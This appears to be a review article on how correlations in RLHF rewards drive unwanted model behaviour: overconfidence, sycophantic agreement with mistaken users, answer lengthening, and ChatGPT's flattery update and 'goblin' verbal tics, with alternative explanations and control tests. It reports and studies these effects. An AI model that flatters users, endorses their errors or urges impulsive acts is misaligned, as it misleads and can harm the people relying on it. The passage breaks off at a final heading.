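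Overconfidence can also develop without a reward model. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several reward formulas in training runs on small Qwen and Gemma models. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfident models. Formulas based on the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, produced well-calibrated ones. A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on stated confidence, so it doesn't penalize overstatement. The covariance theorem suggests that such a reward could even increase confidence. If the base policy's confident answers are more often correct than its hesitant ones, rewarding correctness makes confident answers more common. The comparison doesn't test this explanation directly.

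### Agreement with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues tested it with factual questions to which the user adds a mistaken guess. For example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other tests, the user replies to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

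For each prompt, the researchers instructed the model to write 64 answers supporting the user's view and 64 correcting the user. They then scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward gap was positive, favoring agreement over correction. The rate was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts. It was similar across three reward models with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, so a larger reward model didn't help.

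Correction therefore received a higher reward than agreement on most prompts, so these reward models didn't generally favor agreement with users. But a reward that favors agreement on a third of prompts still encourages many errors.

Some of the measured gap may come from style. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have favored the encouraging or assertive tone of the agreeing answers. They also didn't control for length. In some of their prompt variants, the user suggests the correct answer, so rewarding agreement there wouldn't be a mistake.

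They next tested whether the gap predicts behavior. They split the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, then applied best-of-n to a different model that was given no instruction to agree or correct. As n increased, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap.

Although best-of-n picks whatever the reward model scores highest, this result wasn't guaranteed, because Shapira and colleagues had measured the gaps on answers that other models were instructed to write. The experiment shows that the direction of a gap can carry over to answers that a new model writes on its own. It also suggests that reversals like the one in their constructed example, where rare high-scoring answers overturn the average gap, weren't common enough to change the overall pattern.

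Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts into two groups by the sign of the reward gap, so a gap of 0.01 points counted the same as a gap of 1 point, although their effects on a trained policy could differ enormously. They didn't test whether prompts with larger gaps changed more. Their result supports using reward gaps to predict which way a behavior will move, but not how far.

They also compared a fine-tuned model with a PPO-trained version of it and found that the PPO version agreed with mistaken users more often. This result is harder to connect to the measured gaps, because most of them favored correction. A minority of prompts can dominate the average if their gaps are larger, or if the base policy splits its probability more evenly between answers there. The reward model used in the PPO training may also have differed from those that Shapira and colleagues measured.

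Other evidence on agreement with the user is just as mixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery with questions in which the user expresses an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" People preferred the more flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models did so slightly less often. Although these averages are close, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

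Language models acting as judges preferred the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time. Shapira and colleagues suggest replacing human feedback with feedback from explicit rules or other models so that the reward doesn't inherit raters' biases, but this could make the problem worse if those models also favor flattery. Flattery isn't the same as agreeing with a factual error, though, and a model that favors flattery might still penalize false statements.

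The labels remain the least certain part of the explanation. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that raters are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. They conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people with a mistaken belief are likely to prefer answers that confirm it. They haven't tested this, which would require prompt writers and independent raters to label the same answers.

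## Flattery and goblins in deployed ChatGPT models

ChatGPT users can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Shapira and colleagues expected the preference for agreement to be strongest when, as here, the rater also wrote the prompt. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, trained partly on these ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. A year later, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to a reward for a playful style. Almost all the evidence on both cases comes from OpenAI, which has published its conclusions and some percentages but not the underlying data.

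### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. Besides complimenting users, the model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

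OpenAI said in a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one that OpenAI published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

According to the longer account, OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weights it gives them affect the result. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks user feedback probably made the shift larger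 because it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

Suppose, for example, that flattering answers score 0.10 points lower than other answers on the primary reward and 0.30 points higher on the user-feedback reward. If the primary reward has all the weight, the reward gap is −0.10. If it has 70% of the weight and user feedback has 30%, the gap is 0.7 × (−0.10) + 0.3 × 0.30, or +0.02. With a β of 0.04 and a base rate of 20%, the share of flattering answers at the optimum would be 2% in the first case and 29% in the second, even though the scores on each reward are the same in both cases.

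Rescaling could weaken the primary reward even if nobody lowered its weight. If the training code divides the total reward by its standard deviation, adding an independent signal that varies as much as the first raises the standard deviation by a factor of 1.41. Each point of the primary reward then counts for 29% less. OpenAI hasn't said how it combines its signals, so either explanation is possible.

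In the WebGPT experiments, the reward model itself favored length. Here, one part of the reward apparently worked against flattery all along, and flattery spread when the balance between the reward signals shifted. The relevant gap in such a case is in the total reward, which someone auditing each signal separately could misjudge.

### Why the checks missed the flattery

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

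The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because OpenAI's A/B tests measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward came from. If the model had learned to earn a thumbs-up by agreeing with people, that would have looked like an improvement in the test.

The update changed several things about the model at once, and the rollback reversed them all together, so neither shows which change mattered. Isolating the effect of the user-feedback reward would require training the model again with every change except that one, and OpenAI reports no such run. It also doesn't report the weight of the new reward, the reward gap between flattering and other answers, or the rate of flattery before and after the update. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It says that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that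 it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The incident is therefore good evidence that a training update can make a deployed model noticeably more flattering and still pass the developer's tests. It is much weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings were the cause, and it can't show how large a bias in those ratings would have been enough to cause the change. Outsiders can't easily investigate either question. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that software developers can still use GPT-4o, but tests of another version wouldn't measure the one that OpenAI withdrew.

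### Goblins in one personality

Creature words are easier to measure than flattery. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that counting phrases measures surface language, while identifying sycophancy requires comparing what a model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overly familiar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked OpenAI to include those words in the investigation. Since the release, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

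The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time there was evidence of a cause. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one option, Nerdy, called for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

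The prompt explains some of this difference, since it calls for the kind of writing in which a goblin might appear, but it can't explain growth over time unless the prompt also changed. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. The last column of the table below converts these figures into changes in log-odds, assuming that goblins appeared in only a small share of answers.

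| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Approximate change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 3.7 |
| Quirky | +737% | 2.1 |
| Friendly | +265% | 1.3 |
| Default | +64% | 0.5 |
| Efficient and Professional | fell | negative |

Under GPT-5.2, Nerdy responses may have mentioned goblins only about three times as often as other responses. This estimate assumes that Nerdy's 66.7% share of goblin mentions describes GPT-5.4, and that mentions in all other responses rose by 64%, as they did in the default personality. If so, most of the 78-fold difference appeared between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released a few months apart.

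These figures are all relative. A 175% increase could mean a rise from one answer in a million to 2.75 in a million, or from 1% to 2.75%. For a rare word, the relative increase is enough to estimate the change in log-odds, which is what the reweighting formula predicts. But it isn't enough to work out how many people saw the word "goblin", or whether the model used it often enough in training for a reward to have an effect.

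### What the reward audit compared

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to measure the reward gap between answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

This is stronger evidence than the GPT-4o accounts offer, because it connects a particular reward to a particular behavior in the training data. But the percentage is the share of datasets in which the gap was positive, however small, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the average gap in points. Without the average gap and β, nobody can calculate whether the reward was large enough to produce the growth in the table.

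Like the early correlations between length and reward, the comparison also doesn't isolate a single feature. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. A test like the one Zhang and colleagues used for formatting would replace "a little goblin in the code" with "a small bug in the code" and score both versions. OpenAI reports no such test, so the word itself may have raised the reward less than the comparison suggests. This matters less for training, because words that merely accompany a rewarded style become more common too.

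Laboratory results suggest that how often a word appears in a model's initial outputs should matter a great deal. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judge models with a hidden preference for one animal over another scored a second model's outputs, under rules that blocked the animals' names. Words that merely implied an animal carried the preference in only one setting, where 17.1% of the second model's initial outputs already contained a word implying a slug. Words implying any other animal appeared in at most 0.3% of those outputs.

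Goblins are presumably much rarer than that in ordinary answers, but the Nerdy prompt may have produced enough examples to reward. OpenAI hasn't published the real rates, but if goblins appeared in one in 100,000 ordinary answers and one in 1,000 Nerdy answers, the prompt would produce a hundred times as many goblins in the same number of training answers. A prompt can therefore make a rare behavior common enough to reward, and the behavior may then spread to conversations where it was previously too rare.

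### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. The formulas for the optimal policy treat each prompt separately, so they predict no change in answers written without it. To check for such a change, OpenAI tracked how often creature words appeared with and without the prompt during training. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred.

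Mentions can rise by the same proportion in both conditions but by different amounts. If they rose tenfold, they might have gone from 0.1% to 1% with the prompt and from 0.001% to 0.01% without it. One would expect this pattern if training had raised the model's general tendency to write "goblin" while the prompt still determined how often an occasion to use the word arose.

We would also expect this if something else in the training favored creature words under every prompt. A parallel run without the Nerdy reward would help distinguish transfer from a common cause, but OpenAI doesn't describe one. The finding that the Nerdy reward favored these words makes transfer more plausible but doesn't rule out a common cause.

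In actual use, mentions rose about fortyfold in the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but only 1.64-fold in the default one. In log-odds, the default personality's change was about 13% of Nerdy's. These figures needn't conflict with the earlier ones, which OpenAI tracked during training, because they compare finished models in real conversations. Still, the near-equal growth in training clearly didn't carry over to users.

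Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similarly uneven spread in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a laboratory study inspired by the case. They trained small open models to include the word "Goblin" in every answer under one system prompt, then tested them under others. They repeated this with 15 system prompts and with three other behaviors, such as sycophancy. A behavior generally spread more widely when the training prompt put the model in a state similar to its default one. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the models mentioned goblins under many other prompts too. After training under a playful persona, the mention rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than the average under the others.

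Zhao and colleagues then used ordinary web text to train a model to answer under the playful prompt as it normally would with no system prompt. After this, when they trained the goblin habit under the playful prompt, it spread a little more, and the difference fell to 51.3 points. This suggests that the similarity between a persona and the default affects how far a habit spreads. However, these models trained on examples that always contained the word, which is a much stronger training signal than a reward that tends to favor it. The study helps explain why a habit might spread beyond its original prompt, but it doesn't show how large a reward that takes.

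### How the habit reached GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. In its release note, which the website devicebase reproduced, OpenAI said this would simplify the options and improve response quality, and didn't mention goblins. Goblin mentions under GPT-5.4 then dropped. The drop doesn't show that the model had changed. If a personality produces two-thirds of the mentions, moving its users to the default personality will immediately remove most of those mentions.

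GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did with that personality off. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which one model's rewarded answers become training examples for the next. The reward favored playful answers, some of which contained creature words, and OpenAI reused such answers for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

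The loop can also spread a habit beyond the prompt that produced it. If developers train the next model on Nerdy answers without the Nerdy system prompt, it learns to write that way by default. OpenAI doesn't say whether its training examples kept their system prompts.

The case also doesn't separate the effect of the old answers from that of the reward. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, and a model can be trained on the Nerdy reward even if the finished product doesn't offer that personality. The habit could therefore have come from the fine-tuning data, from fresh training on the same reward, or from both. A clean test would be to train the model without the reward, once with the creature examples and once without them. The case does show that removing a feature from a product doesn't remove its effects from models already in training.

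When employees noticed the goblins in early tests of GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that users found the instruction after the release, and that the attention it drew apparently prompted OpenAI's public explanation. OpenAI says it has also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it gives no figures for how well this worked. As of October 1, 2026, Wu and colleagues had found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models.

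The habit is hard to test from outside OpenAI. In *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a LessWrong user describes asking GPT models several questions, ten times each. When asked what they would discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the three later models never did. The user treats such results as evidence against an RLHF explanation. But if a model mentioned goblins in one answer in a hundred, ten answers would contain none about 90% of the time. If it mentioned them in one in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one.

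## Other explanations for the same shifts

In the length, formatting and goblin cases, a small correlation in the reward seems to have caused a large change in behavior. If it did, repeating the training run without that correlation, and with everything else unchanged, would produce a much smaller change. Few of the published cases include such a repeat, so other explanations are possible. At least five could account for some of the same shifts, and several could be true at once.

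### The feature may be worth having

Some of the growth in length may be an improvement. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the same questions in its usual way, concisely, and in detail, then scored the answers with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. People preferred the detailed answer to the usual one 61.6% of the time, but preferred the concise answer to the usual one only 10.8% of the time. A reward model that favors detail therefore at least partly reflects what people prefer. On this explanation, the reward did cause the growth, but its correlation with length was not accidental.

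Human ratings of answers at many lengths, including the lengths reached in training, could show how much of the growth is wanted. If ratings stopped rising at 150 tokens but the policy's answers grew to 230, quality couldn't justify the last 80 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues came close to this test with news summaries, whose ratings rose with length. But raters may themselves be biased toward length, so the test also needs answers padded with words that add no content.

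### The loss function may lengthen answers

Answers can also get longer when the reward has nothing to do with length. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced part of the growth in reasoning models' answers to the way GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in the answer. Each token in a long answer therefore counts for less.

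Suppose a model writes four answers to a math problem. Two are right and earn 1 point each, and two are wrong and earn nothing. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1.

| Answer | Advantage | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
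| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 |

Training pushes the tokens of the short answers four times as hard as those of the long ones, up when the answer is right and down when it is wrong. This favors brevity when the model is right and length when it is wrong.

In this example the two effects cancel because the weights at each length add up to zero. Wrong answers would get longer and right answers shorter, but the average length would change little. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that the contributions of right and wrong answers generally balance in GRPO, so the length bias doesn't matter much there. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens.

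Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that the effect in GRPO can still be considerable. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, giving 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. One run used GRPO, and the other used Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by length and the division by the group's standard deviation. Answers grew longer in both runs while the reward was rising. Once the reward was improving more slowly, answers kept growing only under GRPO. Wrong answers on test problems were also much shorter under Dr. GRPO. The growth shared by both runs must have another cause, perhaps that longer reasoning solves more problems. Because Dr. GRPO drops both divisions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

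*RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides evidence for the same mechanism from a simpler fine-tuning method. Models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on right ones.

Liu and colleagues found GRPO's flaw in all five popular open-source implementations of PPO that they examined. Each divided the loss by answer length, although the PPO formula doesn't call for it. RLHF experiments that used such code may have lengthened answers partly for this reason. The flaw is unlikely to explain most of the growth that Singhal and colleagues measured, because their PPO runs lengthened answers by very different amounts on different datasets, and training against a reward model that favored shorter answers didn't lengthen them at all.

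DPO lengthens answers too. In Hu and colleagues' comparison of TÜLU 2 models before and after DPO, average length rose by 39% at 7 billion parameters, 44% at 13 billion and 45% at 70 billion. Part of this could be because DPO's loss sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, a 100-token answer gains 1 in total and a 300-token answer gains 3. Training can therefore separate a long chosen answer from a short rejected one with a smaller change per token. But the same is true when the long answer is the rejected one, so this should mainly magnify any bias toward length already in the labels. The TÜLU comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the loss and how much from the labels.

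Best-of-n has no loss function, so it offers a simple check. If the highest-scoring of several answers also tends to be longer, the reward must favor length, either directly or through something that accompanies it. A more direct check is to train twice on the same reward, with and without the division by length in the loss.

### The policy may tie the feature to quality

A useless feature can spread if the policy's better answers happen to contain it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it gave either a good answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a bad answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. In a survey with human raters, the figures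 were 36% and 1.3%.

A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings learned to reward the keyword "AI" itself. Given two answers with similar content, it scored the one containing "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. PPO against this reward model raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%, and DPO did the same. So far, this is an ordinary case of a reward model learning an incidental correlation.

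Hahm and colleagues then replaced their reward model with four public ones that had never seen the biased data. On pairs with similar content, all four usually preferred the answer without the keyword "AI". Best-of-n sampling with each model still made the keyword more common, because the policy's answers with "AI" were better in other ways.

| Reward model | Prefers "AI" when the content is similar | Average reward of the policy's answers with "AI" | Average reward without "AI" |
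|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | −6.3 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 6.4 | −0.1 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Adding the keyword to an otherwise similar answer lowered the average score from Skywork-Reward by 4.5 points. But among the answers the policy wrote, those with the keyword scored 31 points higher.

The result fits the covariance theorem. It also shows that two measurements of a "reward gap" can have opposite signs. The gap among the policy's natural answers predicts which way the feature will move. The gap between matched answers, which differ only in the feature, shows whether the reward model rewards the feature itself. If the natural gap is positive and the matched gap is zero or negative, something else in the answers is responsible for the positive gap.

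Two control experiments help to separate these causes. When Hahm and colleagues trained a policy whose answers were about equally good with and without the keyword, best-of-n no longer made the keyword more common. With only a slight difference in quality, it rose from 11% to 33% of answers as n went from 1 to 16. (Here each policy had a reward model trained on rankings of its own answers.)

The other experiment started from ordinary models that didn't tie the keyword to quality, and used PPO with reward models trained on the biased data. By the checkpoint with the best win rate, the keyword's share had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. A biased reward can therefore spread a feature even when the policy doesn't already tie it to quality. These increases were much smaller than the rise to nearly 100%, but the models also differed, so the comparison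 doesn't measure how much of that rise came from the tie to quality.

The link to quality in these experiments was artificial and usually very strong, and the paper leaves open whether ordinary training produces a similar one. Weaker links are plausible, though, and could have contributed to the increase in lists in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and in mentions of goblins in ChatGPT.

### Training may strengthen habits whatever the reward

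*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against a simple reward explanation. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

The model already tended to reason through problems by writing code without running it. Under spurious rewards, which include random rewards and rewards for wrong answers, the share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%, an increase of at least 1.6 in log-odds. At the optimum with a β of 0.04, a deliberate bonus of about 0.06 points would have the same effect. A random reward has an average gap of zero between answers with and without code, so the formulas predict no change.

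Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, a limit on probability changes that GRPO shares with PPO. If the limit is 20% of a token's current probability, a token at 50% can gain 10 percentage points, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. The effects of random rewards would otherwise cancel out over many updates, but this asymmetry could favor whatever the model already tends to write.

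Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated limits on the size of this clipping bias and concluded that it is too small for the model to learn anything useful from it. In their account, clipping lowers the policy's entropy, making its outputs less varied, but lower entropy alone doesn't guarantee better accuracy. They also found gains in Llama and QwQ models. They suggest that random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by chance. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives clipping a larger role, treating the improvement as a predictable result of the lower entropy.

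Another possibility is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable improvements. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment and found a clear gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but little or no benefit for a Llama model.

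The starting scores may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make this criticism of several papers in this area, including *Spurious Rewards*. Liu and colleagues found that removing the usual prompt template raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 50.6% to 69.0% without any training. A model that learns to cope with an unsuitable format can therefore appear to have learned mathematics.

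Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, addressed some of these objections with newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models couldn't have memorized. They compared OLMo-2, an open model, at the end of its main pretraining with a slightly later version that had also trained on some more specialized text. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When trained on the earlier version's answers, the earlier version gained an average of 0.6 points in accuracy and the later version gained 4.5. When trained on the later version's answers, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points. Since the answers and rewards were identical within each comparison, the difference between the two versions' gains must come from the model being trained.

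Most of the average gain of 4.5 points came from one run, which went from 13.5% to 80%. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. With the later version's answers, the average gain would still be almost 12 points without the best run.

The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. They conclude that the effect depends on abilities the model already has and on what the prompt brings out. This is convincing, but it doesn't identify which part of the update strengthens those abilities. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question.

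For accidental reward correlations, whether training strengthens common habits by itself matters more than what caused the accuracy gains. If training lowers entropy, it probably strengthens at least some of these habits. Lower entropy might also help explain why win rates improved when Singhal and colleagues rewarded only length.

But the explanation fits other cases poorly. Zhang and colleagues' starting model almost never used bold text, yet bold text became common after three rounds of DPO. A process that strengthens common patterns should have made bold text even rarer. DPO also doesn't clip updates the way GRPO does.

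A second training run with shuffled rewards would directly test whether a feature's growth depends on its correlation with reward. Each answer would receive the score of a randomly chosen answer to the same prompt, so the scores would have the same average and spread but no systematic connection with length, lists or anything else. If the feature grew as much as in the original run, the correlation wasn't needed to produce that growth.

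### The judge may share the bias

Judge bias can't explain the growth from 100 to 230 tokens, because a program counts the tokens. It matters when the outcome is a win rate, or when a language model classifies answers as flattering or not. A judge biased toward long answers can make padding look like improvement, and one biased toward flattery may fail to recognize flattering answers. OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update had a similar weakness.

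A judge's agreement with people does not fully validate it. Hu and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare GPT-4's concise and detailed answers with its usual ones. The length-matched columns instead use reference answers of similar length.

| Answers | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4, corrected for length | People, length-matched | GPT-4, length-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
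| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |

GPT-4 favored detailed answers over concise ones by 50 percentage points, and people did so by 51. This could mean that GPT-4 judged the answers well, or that both favored length too much. The statistical correction moved GPT-4's verdicts away from people's, probably because it removed some of the deserved credit for extra information along with the bias.

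Matching the lengths before the comparison avoids that problem, and can make the gains from training look smaller. On the standard test, DPO raised the win rates of the three TÜLU 2 models by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. Against references of similar length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, which is 16% to 32% less.

Hahm and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a judge on matched pairs of answers with and without "AI", and it preferred the version without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Its high rankings of answers with "AI" therefore can't have come from a bias toward the keyword. The researchers also compared its verdicts with those of other language models, but this is weaker evidence because several models can share a bias.

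### What a clean test needs

A test of the causal claim would compare two runs that differ only in whether the reward correlates with the feature, such as length. Both runs would use the same loss function, so any lengthening it caused by itself would appear in both. A third run with shuffled rewards would show how much the feature grows when the reward carries no information.

Removing the correlation without making the reward worse in other ways is hard. A reward model retrained on different data may also judge accuracy differently. Keeping the reward model and subtracting a fixed amount for the feature is easier, but this may also remove some of the reward for the quality that accompanies it. Researchers should then measure the reward gap in both natural and matched answers to see whether the reward came from the feature itself or from something that accompanies it.

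Each version also needs several runs with different random seeds. Detecting a difference d between two averages with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes roughly 16 · (s/d)² runs of each version, where s is the standard deviation between runs. If s were 15 tokens for average length, detecting a 20-token difference would take about nine runs of each version. A 130-token difference would be obvious from one run of each, though estimating s would still take a few more. The formula assumes roughly normal variation, so results like Mao and colleagues', where one run produced most of the average gain, would require many more runs.

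Researchers should measure the feature directly, before and after training, on prompts that weren't used in training. A program can measure length or count a particular word. Testing for flattery or overconfidence requires questions with known answers, or human raters who don't know which run produced which answer.

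## What happens when the correlation is removed or penalized

Published corrections for reward biases are the closest substitute for the missing control runs. But researchers usually correct a bias to improve the model, not to test a cause, so many corrections change several things at once.

### Corrections to the preference data

Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the data behind their reward models. In length balancing, they dropped comparisons until longer answers won as often as they lost at every size of length difference. In augmentation, they added 25% more pairs, each ranking an answer that had lost its original comparison above a good answer to a different question. This rewards relevance and slightly favors short answers, because losing answers tend to be shorter. In the third change, they kept only the comparisons on which an earlier reward model had little confidence,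 about half of the total.

Each cell of the table gives the correlation between length and reward on the same prompt, then the average length after PPO. The base policies' answers averaged 100, 203 and 59 tokens.

| Reward model's training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72, 230 tokens | 0.55, 257 tokens | 0.67, 94 tokens |
| Length-balanced | −0.13, no PPO result | −0.09, 148 tokens | 0.62, 82 tokens |
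| Augmented | 0.35, 139 tokens | 0.37, 256 tokens | 0.43, 112 tokens |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 0.67, 141 tokens | 0.31, 244 tokens | 0.57, 97 tokens |

The balanced Stack run is the best evidence here that the correlation caused answers to grow longer. Without the correlation, answers became 27% shorter than the base policy's. AlpacaFarm's judges also preferred them to the standard PPO model's answers 57% of the time, although they were 109 tokens shorter on average. If the judges favored length, that bias would have lowered the 57% figure.

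The run isn't a perfect control, because balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. The drop came partly from removing length as a useful clue to the labels. But lower accuracy alone wouldn't be expected to make answers shorter than they were at the start.

On RLCD, balancing the labels barely changed the correlation between length and reward, which stayed at 0.62. Answers still grew by 23 tokens, compared with 35 without balancing. This is also consistent with the correlation causing the growth. On WebGPT, where length had grown the most, the balanced reward model agreed with only 52.6% of labels, barely better than chance. Singhal and colleagues report no PPO result for that model, so the most interesting control is missing.

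The other corrections fit this pattern less well. On RLCD, augmentation lowered the correlation to 0.43, but answers grew longer than under standard PPO. On WebGPT, training on low-confidence pairs barely changed the correlation but reduced length growth from 130 tokens to 41. This may be because a reward model trained only on such pairs gives all answers similar scores, which would weaken its effect at the same β.

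### Corrections to the training run

Singhal and colleagues also tried changing PPO instead of the reward model. Tripling the KL coefficient greatly reduced length growth only on WebGPT, and the resulting answers beat standard PPO's only 43–45% of the time. Dividing the rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation cut average length to 128 tokens on WebGPT and 82 on RLCD, but again lowered the reward. Both changes weaken optimization as a whole, so they don't show which part of the reward lengthened the answers.

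A length penalty is more specific. Singhal and colleagues used

training reward = r + σ · (1 − length/N)

where σ is a running estimate of the standard deviation of the rewards and N is close to the base policy's average length. On RLCD, N was 50, so every 50 extra tokens cost one standard deviation. Answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, and they beat standard PPO's 44% of the time.

On WebGPT and Stack, the reward failed to rise during training with the penalty. Singhal and colleagues think such failures show how much PPO relies on length. This is plausible for WebGPT, where only 2% of the original gain in reward remained among outputs of equal length, so cancelling the reward for length would have left little to learn. But PPO runs can also fail for unrelated reasons.

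A successful length penalty is weaker evidence about why answers got longer than a balanced reward model is, because a large enough penalty would shorten answers whatever had lengthened them, including a flaw in the loss function.

### A length penalty that raised stated confidence

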